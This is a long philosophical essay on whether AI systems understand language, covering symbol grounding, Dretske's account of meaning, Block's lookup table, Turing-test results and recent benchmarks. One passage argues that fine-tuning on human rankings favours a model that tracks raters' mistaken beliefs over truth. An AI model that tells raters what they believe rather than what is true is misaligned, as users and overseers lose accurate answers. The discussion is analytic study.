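Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. The problem is how the symbols in an AI system could have meaning of their own, not just meaning that people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his illustration in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition consists of more characters that the learner has to look up, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for.

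Harnad's concern was narrower than Searle's, since he wanted to know how symbols could have meaning whether or not the system understood anything. He was also more optimistic. He proposed connecting some symbols to the senses, using neural networks that learn which features of an image or sound stay the same across a category. Other symbols could then get their meaning from combinations of these. In his best-known example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes learns what a zebra is by hearing that it is a horse with stripes.

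Very few words need a direct connection to what they refer to. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) reports that he and his colleagues found about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. A word like "apple" is directly connected for someone who can recognise apples and do things with them. Blind people can learn a great deal about colours from what others tell them because they have already connected plenty of words to what they hear, touch and do. A system that has only text has not connected any, so according to Harnad it can only go from words to other words, without ever reaching what they mean.

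Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting words to the senses only connects one kind of inner state to another. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network would link the word "dog" to the look, sound and feel of dogs in great detail, but it would have no more contact with dogs than a language model does. So something else must explain how any state, sensory or verbal, comes to be about dogs.

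This is a little unfair to Harnad. He requires a system to recognise and handle real apples, and a network that only predicts recordings has never done that. But being able to pick up apples doesn't explain why some state inside the system means "apple". The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain that.

### From information to meaning

Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that we do the adding by using them. But he thought that a state inside a system could come to mean something without anyone interpreting it, if it had the right history. He started from information and argued that learning could turn it into meaning.

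A state carries information about a condition if the two go together reliably, as smoke goes with fire. On Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if the probability of a fire is 1 given the state and the background circumstances, and less than 1 given the circumstances alone. Information in this sense is everywhere, but it isn't yet meaning, because something with meaning, such as a thought about fire, can be wrong. Smoke can't be wrong in this way, because if a smoke machine is running nearby, smoke doesn't carry the information that there is a fire.

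Learning plays a part when the system starts to use the information. For example, a delivery robot has to cross a car park in winter. Box A in its memory holds 1 when the ground ahead is shiny and 0 otherwise, and in this car park only ice is shiny. Box B holds 1 when the robot's lights are on. Each box is connected to the brake, and the strength of each connection starts at 0.

The robot makes eight training runs with the brake switched off, and there is ice on four of them. On each run, the program adjusts the strength of each box that holds 1, adding 0.25 if the robot slips and subtracting 0.25 if it gets across safely.

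| Box | What sets it to 1 | Icy runs at 1 | Dry runs at 1 | Chance of ice when at 1 | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shiny ground | 4 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| B | Lights on | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 |

Box B carries no information about ice, because the chance of ice is 50% whether the lights are on or not. Box A carried information about ice from the start, but that information had no effect. After training, the engineers switch the brake back on and set it to engage when the strengths of the boxes holding 1 add up to at least 1. Now box A stops the robot in front of ice, and it has this control *because* it was correlated with ice. If the lights had been correlated with ice instead, box B would have gained this control.

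Learning gave box A control of the brake because box A indicated ice, so indicating ice is now its function. On Dretske's account, box A has therefore come to represent ice, which means it can also be wrong. If someone drops a sheet of kitchen foil in the car park a week later and box A goes to 1, the robot brakes and box A is wrong, much as a heart that stops beating has failed at its function. Nobody has to interpret the box for this to be true, and the engineers may not know which box does what.

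One objection is that box A isn't wrong about the foil, because box A means "shiny" and the foil is shiny. Ice and shininess always occurred together in the training runs. The natural reply is that shininess never made the robot slip, so connecting box A to the brake was useful because of the ice. This reply rules out "shiny", but the training runs fit both "slippery" and "ice". The ambiguity matters little for a machine this simple, since nobody expects it to have our concept of ice. It matters more for systems that talk to us, because we would like to know whether their inner states are about the same things as our words.

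Bob could do all of the robot's sums without knowing that box A had anything to do with ice. On Dretske's account, what box A means depends on its history with ice, not on what Bob knows.

It would be a stretch to say that the robot understands ice. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that groups of cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges without understanding anything about them. A large and well-organised collection of states like box A might be enough for understanding in the functional sense. It is much less clear that any number of them would be enough for awareness, and Dretske seems to have distinguished having a belief from being consciously aware that one has it.

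### Could links among symbols be enough?

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport has long argued for a view he calls "syntactic semantics", on which a symbol can get its meaning from links to other symbols in the same system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of this type of view, a computer's state might represent kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to pictures of typical kiwis. The state for "flightless" might in turn consist of a sign for "not" attached to a state for "able to fly". The result is a very large mental dictionary.

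Rapaport has a good answer to the worry that this is Harnad's merry-go-round. Whatever a mind gets from the world arrives as more inner states, so linking a word to something one sees also links one inner state to another. Searle's ticker tape example can then be used against him, because if people understand things although they only ever receive more signals, perhaps more digits can be enough for a program.

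Rapaport compares the man in the room with Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, who learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. Harnad uses Keller to support the opposite conclusion. At a water pump, Keller felt water running over one hand while her teacher spelled "water" into the other. Harnad stresses that she could feel the water. Rapaport argues that both the water and the spelling reached her as sensations, and that she understood when she linked them.

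Links between symbols are not enough to determine what the symbols are about. For example, north is opposite south, east is opposite west, and east is a quarter turn clockwise from north. All of these links would still hold if everyone's "north" meant east, "east" meant south, and so on round the circle, so we couldn't work out from them which way north is. More links would help, such as those from "north" to "polar bear" and "Pole Star", but these words get their meaning from links too. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that indefinitely many networks of symbols are equally coherent, and that something besides the links has to pick out the ones that fit our world.

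They allow an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their role in reasoning. So Rapaport may well be right about logical words, but his view is harder to defend for words such as "hamburger".

Havlík also thinks that Searle exaggerated the gap between syntax and semantics. He argues that even a purely mechanical process has to identify each symbol and locate it in a string, and he calls this minimal semantic content. Even if it is semantic content, Searle already had it in the Chinese room, where he could tell the symbols apart without understanding what they meant.

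### A trained program and its accidental twin

On Dretske's account, a system's history matters even when it makes no difference to what the system does now. Suppose two identical computers run program X with the same weights. The first got its weights from years of training in a robot that bought, cooked and served hamburgers. The second got them when lightning struck a blank disk and happened to leave the same numbers. Both give the same answer to any question about hamburgers, by the same steps.

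Philosophers usually discuss a version of this case with a person instead of a computer. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of you, known as Swampman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske holds that Swampman seems to have thoughts but has none because of his origin, just as a perfect counterfeit banknote is not money because it came from the wrong place. By the same reasoning, the trained computer has a state about hamburgers, but the corresponding state in its twin is not about anything.

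On Dretske's view, then, running X is not enough, as Searle claimed, because both computers run it and only one has states with meaning. This is a version of the extra-condition claim, with a history of learning as the extra condition. But it doesn't support the popular conclusion that computers can't understand. Dretske expected the states of most machines that people build to have no more meaning than Swampman's, though his account apparently allows for meaning in machines that get the right history by learning.

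Searle would no doubt answer by putting Bob inside each computer in turn. Bob would get the same digits and rules both times, would be unable to tell which computer was which, and would understand nothing in either. If someone objected that Bob had missed the training, Searle could have him carry out the training as well.

Searle also had a more general reason for denying that a program's learning history gives its symbols meaning. He held that thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that they are about things in their own right. Written words and the symbols in a computer have only derived intentionality, in his view, because they are about things only through people's interpretation. He also seems to have held that a state with original intentionality must be able to become conscious, and a record of which weights changed, and why, doesn't guarantee that.

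The appeal to Bob fails, because Dretske never claimed that a state's history would be obvious to whoever is handling it. A cashier may not be able to tell a counterfeit from a real banknote, but that doesn't make them the same. What something is about also doesn't always depend on how people interpret it. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it thinks it is of somebody else. Searle therefore needs an argument other than Bob's ignorance to show that meaning requires at least the possibility of consciousness.

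Searle's answer is stronger if understanding means awareness, because a photograph isn't aware of anything and a history of learning may not change that. Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that consciousness of meaning can't. The accusation seems fair, and it explains why Searle's answer can look decisive to someone thinking about awareness and irrelevant to someone thinking about meaning.

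The twins are also a problem for Dretske. If somebody put the second computer into a robot, it could find a restaurant, order a hamburger and complain that it was burned. It would fully understand in the functional sense, but on Dretske's view it would have no thoughts about hamburgers. A defender can rightly say that intuitions about such an improbable event are weak evidence, but Dretske's critics can say the same about the intuition that Bob understands nothing after a quadrillion years of arithmetic.

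History-based views differ in how far back the history has to go. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay, traces the purposes in a language model back to gradient descent, then to the model's designers, and then to evolution, but does not treat this history as necessary for meaning. That seems sensible. If the lightning computer began to learn from its own mistakes, it would be odd to insist that its new states still meant nothing because the computer originated from a disk and a thunderstorm.

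Copies are a more practical problem. A chatbot usually runs on many computers, each with a copy of weights that came from training elsewhere, so most of these computers have never learned anything. The obvious solution is to count the original's training as part of the copy's history, just as a photocopy of a letter about Paris is still about Paris. The lightning computer is different because hamburgers played no part in how it got its weights.

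Nunes and Antunes apply a similar idea to the room. Suppose the man is given a program that simulates a person who knows both English and Chinese. They suggest that the program's symbols could get their meaning from that person's experience, and they object that Searle drew a conclusion about the whole room without specifying where the rules came from. Searle says only that the programmers got good at writing them. The objection is fair if a program's history matters, and it also applies to the program X argument, since X could have come from anywhere.

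### The octopus

Most language models begin by learning from text, without a robot's experience of the world. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that text alone can't teach a system what words mean.

In one thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps into the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It has never seen a coconut and does not know that a certain pattern of clicks stands for one.

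Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, for example, the octopus would have no sensible answer, because it knew nothing about the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like this, and today's models do so routinely. So their prediction was wrong, at least for a system that has read as much as a language model.

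The argument doesn't depend on the prediction, though. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and the octopus has no access to anyone's intentions. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the castaways may never notice the change, but it is still tempting to say that any meaning in the messages comes from the people reading them. This makes the octopus very similar to the man in the Chinese Room. The important difference is that the octopus worked out the patterns for itself, while the man was given a rule book.

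Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that language models probably do capture important aspects of meaning, because much of a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. On this view, we would have to look at how a model's inner states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings. Knowing that it was given only text isn't enough. This is close to Rapaport's view, and it has the advantage of explaining how many words, such as "unicorn", can have meaning without referring to anything a robot could pick up.

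It also has the compass problem. Even if the octopus had a perfect network of links in which "coconut" goes with "tree", "milk" and "hard", we would still need to explain what makes the network about coconuts and not about something else with the same structure. An obvious suggestion is that the messages came from people who were looking at coconuts. This is a claim about causes rather than links among symbols, and Coelho Mollo and Millière base their defence of language models on it.

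### Learning about the world from text

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an inner state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through some chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. These are roughly the conditions that box A met. The title refers to the lists of numbers, or vectors, that language models use in place of Harnad's symbols.

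On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the world has shaped what people write, so a model that learns from the writing gets information about the world indirectly. People rely on indirect chains too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we heard of it from others, who may also have heard of it from others.

Harnad disagrees. He thinks someone can learn about uranium from words because they have already connected other words to things they can see and handle, whereas a text-only model has no such words to build on. He is right that this is a big difference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ from living things in depending completely on people's contact with the world. But they may be addressing a different question from Harnad's. He wants to know what would make words mean something *to* the model,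 while they want to know whether a state in the model is about uranium. For that, it may be enough that a chain of causes leads back to uranium, even if every link lies outside the model.

The second condition is harder to meet. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, whether or not that text is true. If the writer wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is a good prediction after "The capital of Australia is". It is therefore hard to see how this initial training could give an inner state the function of tracking Canberra.

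Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that chatbots get more training after this. People rank several answers to the same question according to norms such as honesty and helpfulness, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Training then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. They argue that, because one of the norms is truth, the chatbot acquires the function of producing true statements, and so misrepresents the world if it outputs that Australia's capital is Sydney. They also suggest, more tentatively, that a few worked examples in a prompt can set a similar standard for the length of a conversation, and that predicting text alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

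The weak point is that the people who do the ranking can be mistaken. If they are wrong about 5 of every 100 questions, a model whose answers depend on what is true pleases them on 95, while one whose answers depend on what they believe pleases them on all 100, so training favours the model that tracks their beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that language models have trouble meeting the second condition. It concludes that before fine-tuning, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

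The problem of ice and shininess arises again here, and it is much harder to dismiss. Ice made the robot slip, so there was a reason to prefer "ice" to "shiny". People reward a chatbot according to what they believe, so the truth affects the reward only by affecting their beliefs. But a school pupil's marks also depend on what the teacher believes, and we still say that the pupil learns about the Romans, not about the teacher's opinions of them. The comparison is imperfect, since the pupil already knows many meaningful words, but it suggests that learning from other people's judgments doesn't automatically mean learning about those judgments.

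The critics' argument is weaker where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a model gets its reward when a piece of code runs correctly, a confident but mistaken rater can't affect the reward. The model's states might then acquire the function of tracking what the code really does. This would give meaning to only some of the model's symbols, and not to "hamburger".

The ICML paper also argues that a system can be competent in ways that matter to the world without having states that are about the world. If so, someone who defends the functional sense of understanding may not need to show that the system's states are about the world.

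### Images, bodies and feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning from pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a model's words to the world. Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions by giving an image and its caption similar vectors. They accept that this connects the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, but they see nothing in the matching task that would give CLIP the function of representing dogs. They therefore conclude that a text-only chatbot with the right feedback may be better connected to the world than CLIP.

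This is hard to accept, and their own argument gives a reason to doubt it. They think a model that only predicts moves in a board game may develop states with the function of tracking the board, because tracking the board is the best way to predict the moves. By the same reasoning, tracking dogs might be the best way to match captions to photographs of dogs, since most of those photographs were produced by light reflected from a real dog.

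The argument is more convincing when applied to robot bodies. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carries them out. If the robot drops the apple, nothing in the language model changes. The model is like someone who writes recipes and never hears how the food turned out, so attaching it to a robot doesn't give its states any new meaning.

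In an experiment by Hill and others in 2020, success did make a difference. An agent explored a virtual room, and when it looked at an unfamiliar object it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then moved everything around, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it did. Whatever state the agent used to find the dax got that role because it helped the agent find it, as Dretske's account requires. Although the dax was virtual, the agent's success depended on where the dax was, not on what anyone thought.

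In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that some recent robots do something similar in the real world. They mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, which are trained on a combination of images, language, the position of the robot's own body and records of its movements. At least some of the inner states in these models persist because they help to choose actions that work. These are the best current examples of what the robot reply describes, and it would be hard to argue that their symbols have no connection with the world. Harnad would still want a robot that nobody could distinguish from a person over a lifetime, and he has argued that even a robot connected to the world might lack the feeling of understanding.

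One reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how this differs from a simple automatic controller, whose settings people also adjust until it behaves well. On a history-based account, the two may differ only in degree. That seems acceptable as long as nobody equates having a state with meaning with understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière are careful not to.

Many systems now combine a language model with other parts. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to change how they act. They divide such an agent into the model and a "harness", the code that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened. If an agent burns one hamburger and makes a note to cook the next for less time, the lesson may be in the note while the model's weights stay unchanged.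 Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the meaning in such a case belongs to the model, the harness or the whole arrangement, a difficulty that the systems reply also raises.

They also raise the possibility that the states have a different meaning from the one we would expect. Training rewards a model for tracking whatever helps with prediction or control, which may not match human concepts. Box A might be about ice, or only about something slippery. A state that reliably occurs with talk of hamburgers might be about something that has no word in English or Chinese.

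## Whether behaviour is enough to show understanding

People usually decide whether someone understands his words by talking to him and seeing whether his answers make sense. They rarely ask where the words got their meaning first. Turing proposed judging machines in much the same way, by their answers in conversation.

### The Turing test and other minds

In the test Turing described in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. Both try to persuade the questioner that they are the human, and the machine passes if questioners can't reliably pick out the person. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing and offered the test in its place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the person correctly after five minutes.

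In *Can computers understand?*, moving finger defended a stricter rule, under which an agent understands if it shows that it does "consistently and repeatedly in the face of all reasonable tests". That requires much more than five minutes of chat. Moving finger later conceded that Turing's test was not definitive, but thought it was the best available, and added that anyone who rejected it for machines would have no reason to believe that other people understand English.

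The other minds reply says that we can't observe other people's understanding directly, so we judge it by what they say and do, and it seems inconsistent to refuse a computer the same treatment. Turing had made a similar point in answer to the objection that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. He said the same was true of people, and that we politely assume everyone thinks instead of arguing about it endlessly.

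In a response quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle said the problem was what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that he must be attributing more than computation and output, because those can exist without the mental state. He added that it was no answer to "feign anesthesia", meaning to pretend not to notice that we have minds.

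How we can tell that something understands is a different question from what understanding is. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is good evidence of a fever, but holding the thermometer against a lamp can produce the same reading without one. Sensible answers could likewise be good evidence of understanding without being what understanding consists of. However, Searle relies on the Chinese Room to argue that the output can exist without the mental state, so his response won't persuade anyone who rejects that argument. It also doesn't explain why evidence that is good enough for people should not be good enough for machines.

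Tournesol suggested that a sensible answer is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a machine than from a person because we already know that human brains can produce understanding, but we don't know whether silicon can. This seems reasonable. A sound-effects studio may well have a dog, but barking inside it is weaker evidence of one than barking behind a garden fence.

Tournesol's reasoning has the awkward consequence that we couldn't judge whether aliens understand anything until we had examined whatever they had in place of brains. The Encyclopedia remarks that withholding judgement until after a brain scan or a post-mortem might offend them, which could be risky. It also mentions a science fiction story, which Pinker cites, about aliens who can't believe that humans think because human heads are full of meat. Those aliens have a reason to want more evidence from humans than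 from one another, but they would be wrong to ignore the evidence they got, and a few long conversations ought to change their minds.

Searle agreed that it would be reasonable to credit a robot with understanding if it behaved exactly like a person and we didn't know how it worked. But he thought we would change our minds once we found out that it was running a program. By contrast, moving finger thought that two agents could work in fundamentally different ways and both understand. The best argument that the inner workings matter comes from Block, who had also defended the systems reply against Searle.

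### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test by a method that hardly anyone would call intelligent. (Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the possibility of such a machine in 1956.) People can only type so much in a test that lasts an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers writing out all the conversations in which the machine's side makes sense. When the questioner types an opening message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. After the questioner's second message, it finds a conversation that begins with all three messages so far, and so on until the hour is up.

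Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside the system that produces it. He did not claim that only one kind of inner process could make behaviour intelligent.

Block's machine is a lookup table, like TheStatutoryApe's wooden cabinet, but the cabinet responds only to the latest question, so it can't even appear to learn. A table that responds to the whole conversation so far can. It could include these entries for an invented word:

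| What the questioner has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| What is a florp? | I don't know. |
| A florp is a cup with no handle. What is a florp? | A cup with no handle. |
| A florp is a feeble excuse. What is a florp? | A feeble excuse. |

The questioner gets a different answer to the same question each time, as if the machine had learned the word, but the table hasn't changed. The programmers wrote a separate entry in advance for every definition anyone might give. So someone who believes that program X would understand because it learns can't use conversation alone to establish that it learns.

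Block's machine is a problem for moving finger's rule. It passes any conversational test that fits within its time limit, and if someone proposes a longer test, we can imagine a longer list. The rule therefore implies that the machine understands.

The functional sense of understanding does not have to lead to this answer, because moving finger's definition includes having and processing information as well as giving the right replies. Suppose that a restaurant moves across town. A person who learns this one fact can then give different directions, parking advice and excuses for being late. Nothing in Block's table corresponds to the restaurant's location, so the programmers would have had to write enormous numbers of separate entries to fit the new address. We could reasonably say that the machine gives the answers of someone who understands but doesn't use information the way understanding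 requires.

A more relaxed view is that understanding is something we attribute to others because it is useful to do so. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, draw on Dennett and the American philosopher Richard Rorty to argue that talk of understanding lets us predict what people will do while ignoring the complicated processes in their heads. They would rather ask when it makes sense to treat a language model this way than whether it "really" understands. This is sensible advice for people who work with language models, but as an account of what understanding is, it has the same difficulty as moving finger's rule, because treating Block's machine as though it understood would predict its replies just as well.

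### The size of the table

Block's machine would need an absurd amount of storage. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for the first word of a conversation, 10,000 for the second, and so on. The number of possible conversations of 100 words is therefore

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

This overstates what the table needs, because most strings of 100 words are nonsense and the table fixes the machine's half of the conversation. But suppose the questioner types 100 words, which takes a few minutes, and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. The table would still need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, which is a hundred billion billion for every atom in the universe.

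The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used figures of this kind to defend the Turing test. He argued that if the test is long enough, no machine like Block's could physically exist. Any table that fit in the universe would leave out nearly everything a questioner might type. On the generous estimate, even a table with an entry for every atom would cover only one possibility in 10²⁰, so a questioner who chose freely would almost certainly find a gap. If a machine keeps giving good answers, it must be producing them in some more compact way. Passing a long test is therefore evidence about how the machine works inside, even though the questioner sees only its answers.

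Language models are too compact to contain a ready-made reply for every conversation. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. It may still have memorised many passages from its training text.

Shieber's argument does not refute Block's main point. If understanding were simply the ability to answer well, Block's machine would understand, however large a universe it needed. Anyone who finds this absurd has to accept that understanding is more than that ability, even though nobody could build the machine. Shieber's argument does remove the worry that a real machine that passes a long test might be a lookup table.

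There are other ways to get the right answers without understanding. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof, but he was responding to cues that people gave without realising it. Showing that a table of sums would be too big for a horse to memorise would not have revealed this, because Hans did not use one. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered it by changing the test so that the questioners did not know the answers.

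Changing the test can't settle whether a machine is aware of what words mean. Suppose a chatbot takes a test, and Bob then sits in a room and works through the same program by hand, with the same random choices. Given enough time, he gets the same answers and the same score. If there were awareness in only the computer or only the room, the score would not show it.

The Encyclopedia raises a similar problem about philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. Because their behaviour is the same, natural selection couldn't favour people over zombies, so it can seem that there is no real difference between them. But evolution might have produced awareness because that is how brains manage to do certain things, and a program might do the same things in another way. Asking a language model whether it is aware doesn't help much either.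 It learned from text by people who are aware and often write about it, so we would expect it to say it is aware whether or not it is.

### Passing for human

As late as 2001, according to the Encyclopedia, Robert Damper dismissed Searle's thought experiment partly because a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was science fiction. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reported that two language models had passed the test in English. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each questioner exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games.

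Some of the models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received the persona of a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, for comparison.

| System | Persona | How often questioners took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
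| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did much better than Turing had predicted. Questioners correctly identified the person only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

These figures are hard to read as measurements of understanding. GPT-4.5 had the same weights with and without the persona, and an instruction to use slang could not plausibly have doubled its understanding of English. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Some questioners judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4.5's score of 73% with the persona can't mean that it understood English better than the people it was competing with.

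The questioners in Jones and Bergen's Turing test study mostly weren't testing understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that it should be only one kind of evidence about intelligence.

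They also reject the idea that the models won by simple tricks alone, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a real person who was trying to seem human. This is a fair point, because short replies in slang can hide a lack of understanding but still have to fit what the questioner said. Doing that in an open-ended conversation takes some understanding in the functional sense, though the test doesn't measure how much.

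Shieber's argument also requires a longer conversation than most of these games, since the median game had only eight messages. If a questioner types 24 words, with ten sensible choices for each, the table needs 10²⁴ entries. Two teaspoons of water contain about that many atoms, so the table is physically possible, although no existing computer is nearly big enough to hold it.

### Defining a concept and using it

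Teachers usually assume that a pupil who can explain what a haiku is could also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that assumption is safe for language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, and do so consistently. Somebody who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions will reveal the mistake. The researchers define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the concept entirely right. A keystone for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways that people do. The researchers use the term "potemkin understanding",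 after the fake villages of Russian legend, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

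- In classification, it had to say whether something was an example of the concept. The models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The published rate is 0.55, because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would stand for guessing.)
- In generation, it had to produce an example that met certain conditions. The models failed 40% of the time.
- In editing, it had to change something so that it became an example, or stopped being one. The models failed 40% of the time here too.

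In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its words did not rhyme. When models judged examples they had produced themselves, GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

This is good evidence that these models' ability to define a concept was a poor guide to their ability to use it. They had only part of what understanding requires in the functional sense. It also supports Tournesol's view that the same answer can be better evidence from a person than from a machine, because we trust short exams based on what we know about people's mistakes.

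The contrast with people is probably less sharp than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest. Plenty of students can recite a definition that they can't apply. The researchers argued that humans who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they supported this with examples rather than a matching test of people. They partly addressed this worry by requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, and found that this made its other answers only modestly more reliable. All seven models are now old, and we can't assume that current ones fail at a similar rate.

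### Learning an unfamiliar game

Definitions and examples of haiku are all over the internet, so a model could have picked up its answers from its training text. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) instead uses small video games that the foundation invented for the test and mostly kept private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures, and each has several levels that build on what the player learned earlier.

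The score depends on how quickly the AI system learns. For each level the system completes, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system took, and squares the result. For example, if the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%, so trying things at random is a very poor strategy. Later levels count for more, and the foundation limits the extra credit for beating the baseline.

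The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes as it plays (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and 100% with a special setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A score of 70.3% is better than it sounds, because a system would get roughly that if it completed every level but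 took about 19% more actions than the baseline.

Of the recent tests, this one bears most directly on whether a program can learn. A player has to find out how a new game works by acting in it, and then use what it learns to win, which is much of what the functional sense requires. The test also provides some evidence against the suspicion that a program can only repeat what its makers put into it, since the makers of GPT-6.2 Astra didn't know the rules of the private games.

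The difference between the harnesses makes it less clear what has learned. The foundation warned in its original paper that a harness can contain human ideas about how to play. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored nothing by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers built, but in another game it scored nothing with or without that harness. If a system does much better with different code around the same model, some of the ability belongs to the combination, as supporters of the systems reply would expect.

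### Getting easy questions right every time

The rule that moving finger proposed requires an agent to succeed "consistently and repeatedly", and most tests of AI don't check for this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sets out to check for it with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

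The questions come in groups of four close variants. To do well on the strictest measure, a model has to answer every question in a group correctly, and do so on repeated attempts. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strictest measure (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Weaker models fell much further, in one case to 18.6%.

Random mistakes explain part of this drop. A system that gets each question right 97% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). People make careless mistakes too, and we don't usually conclude that someone can't count just because he miscounted some mugs. The choice of questions also makes failures look more common than they are in ordinary use, since each group started from a question that at least one of five earlier models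 had got wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also describes significant improvement over the previous six months.

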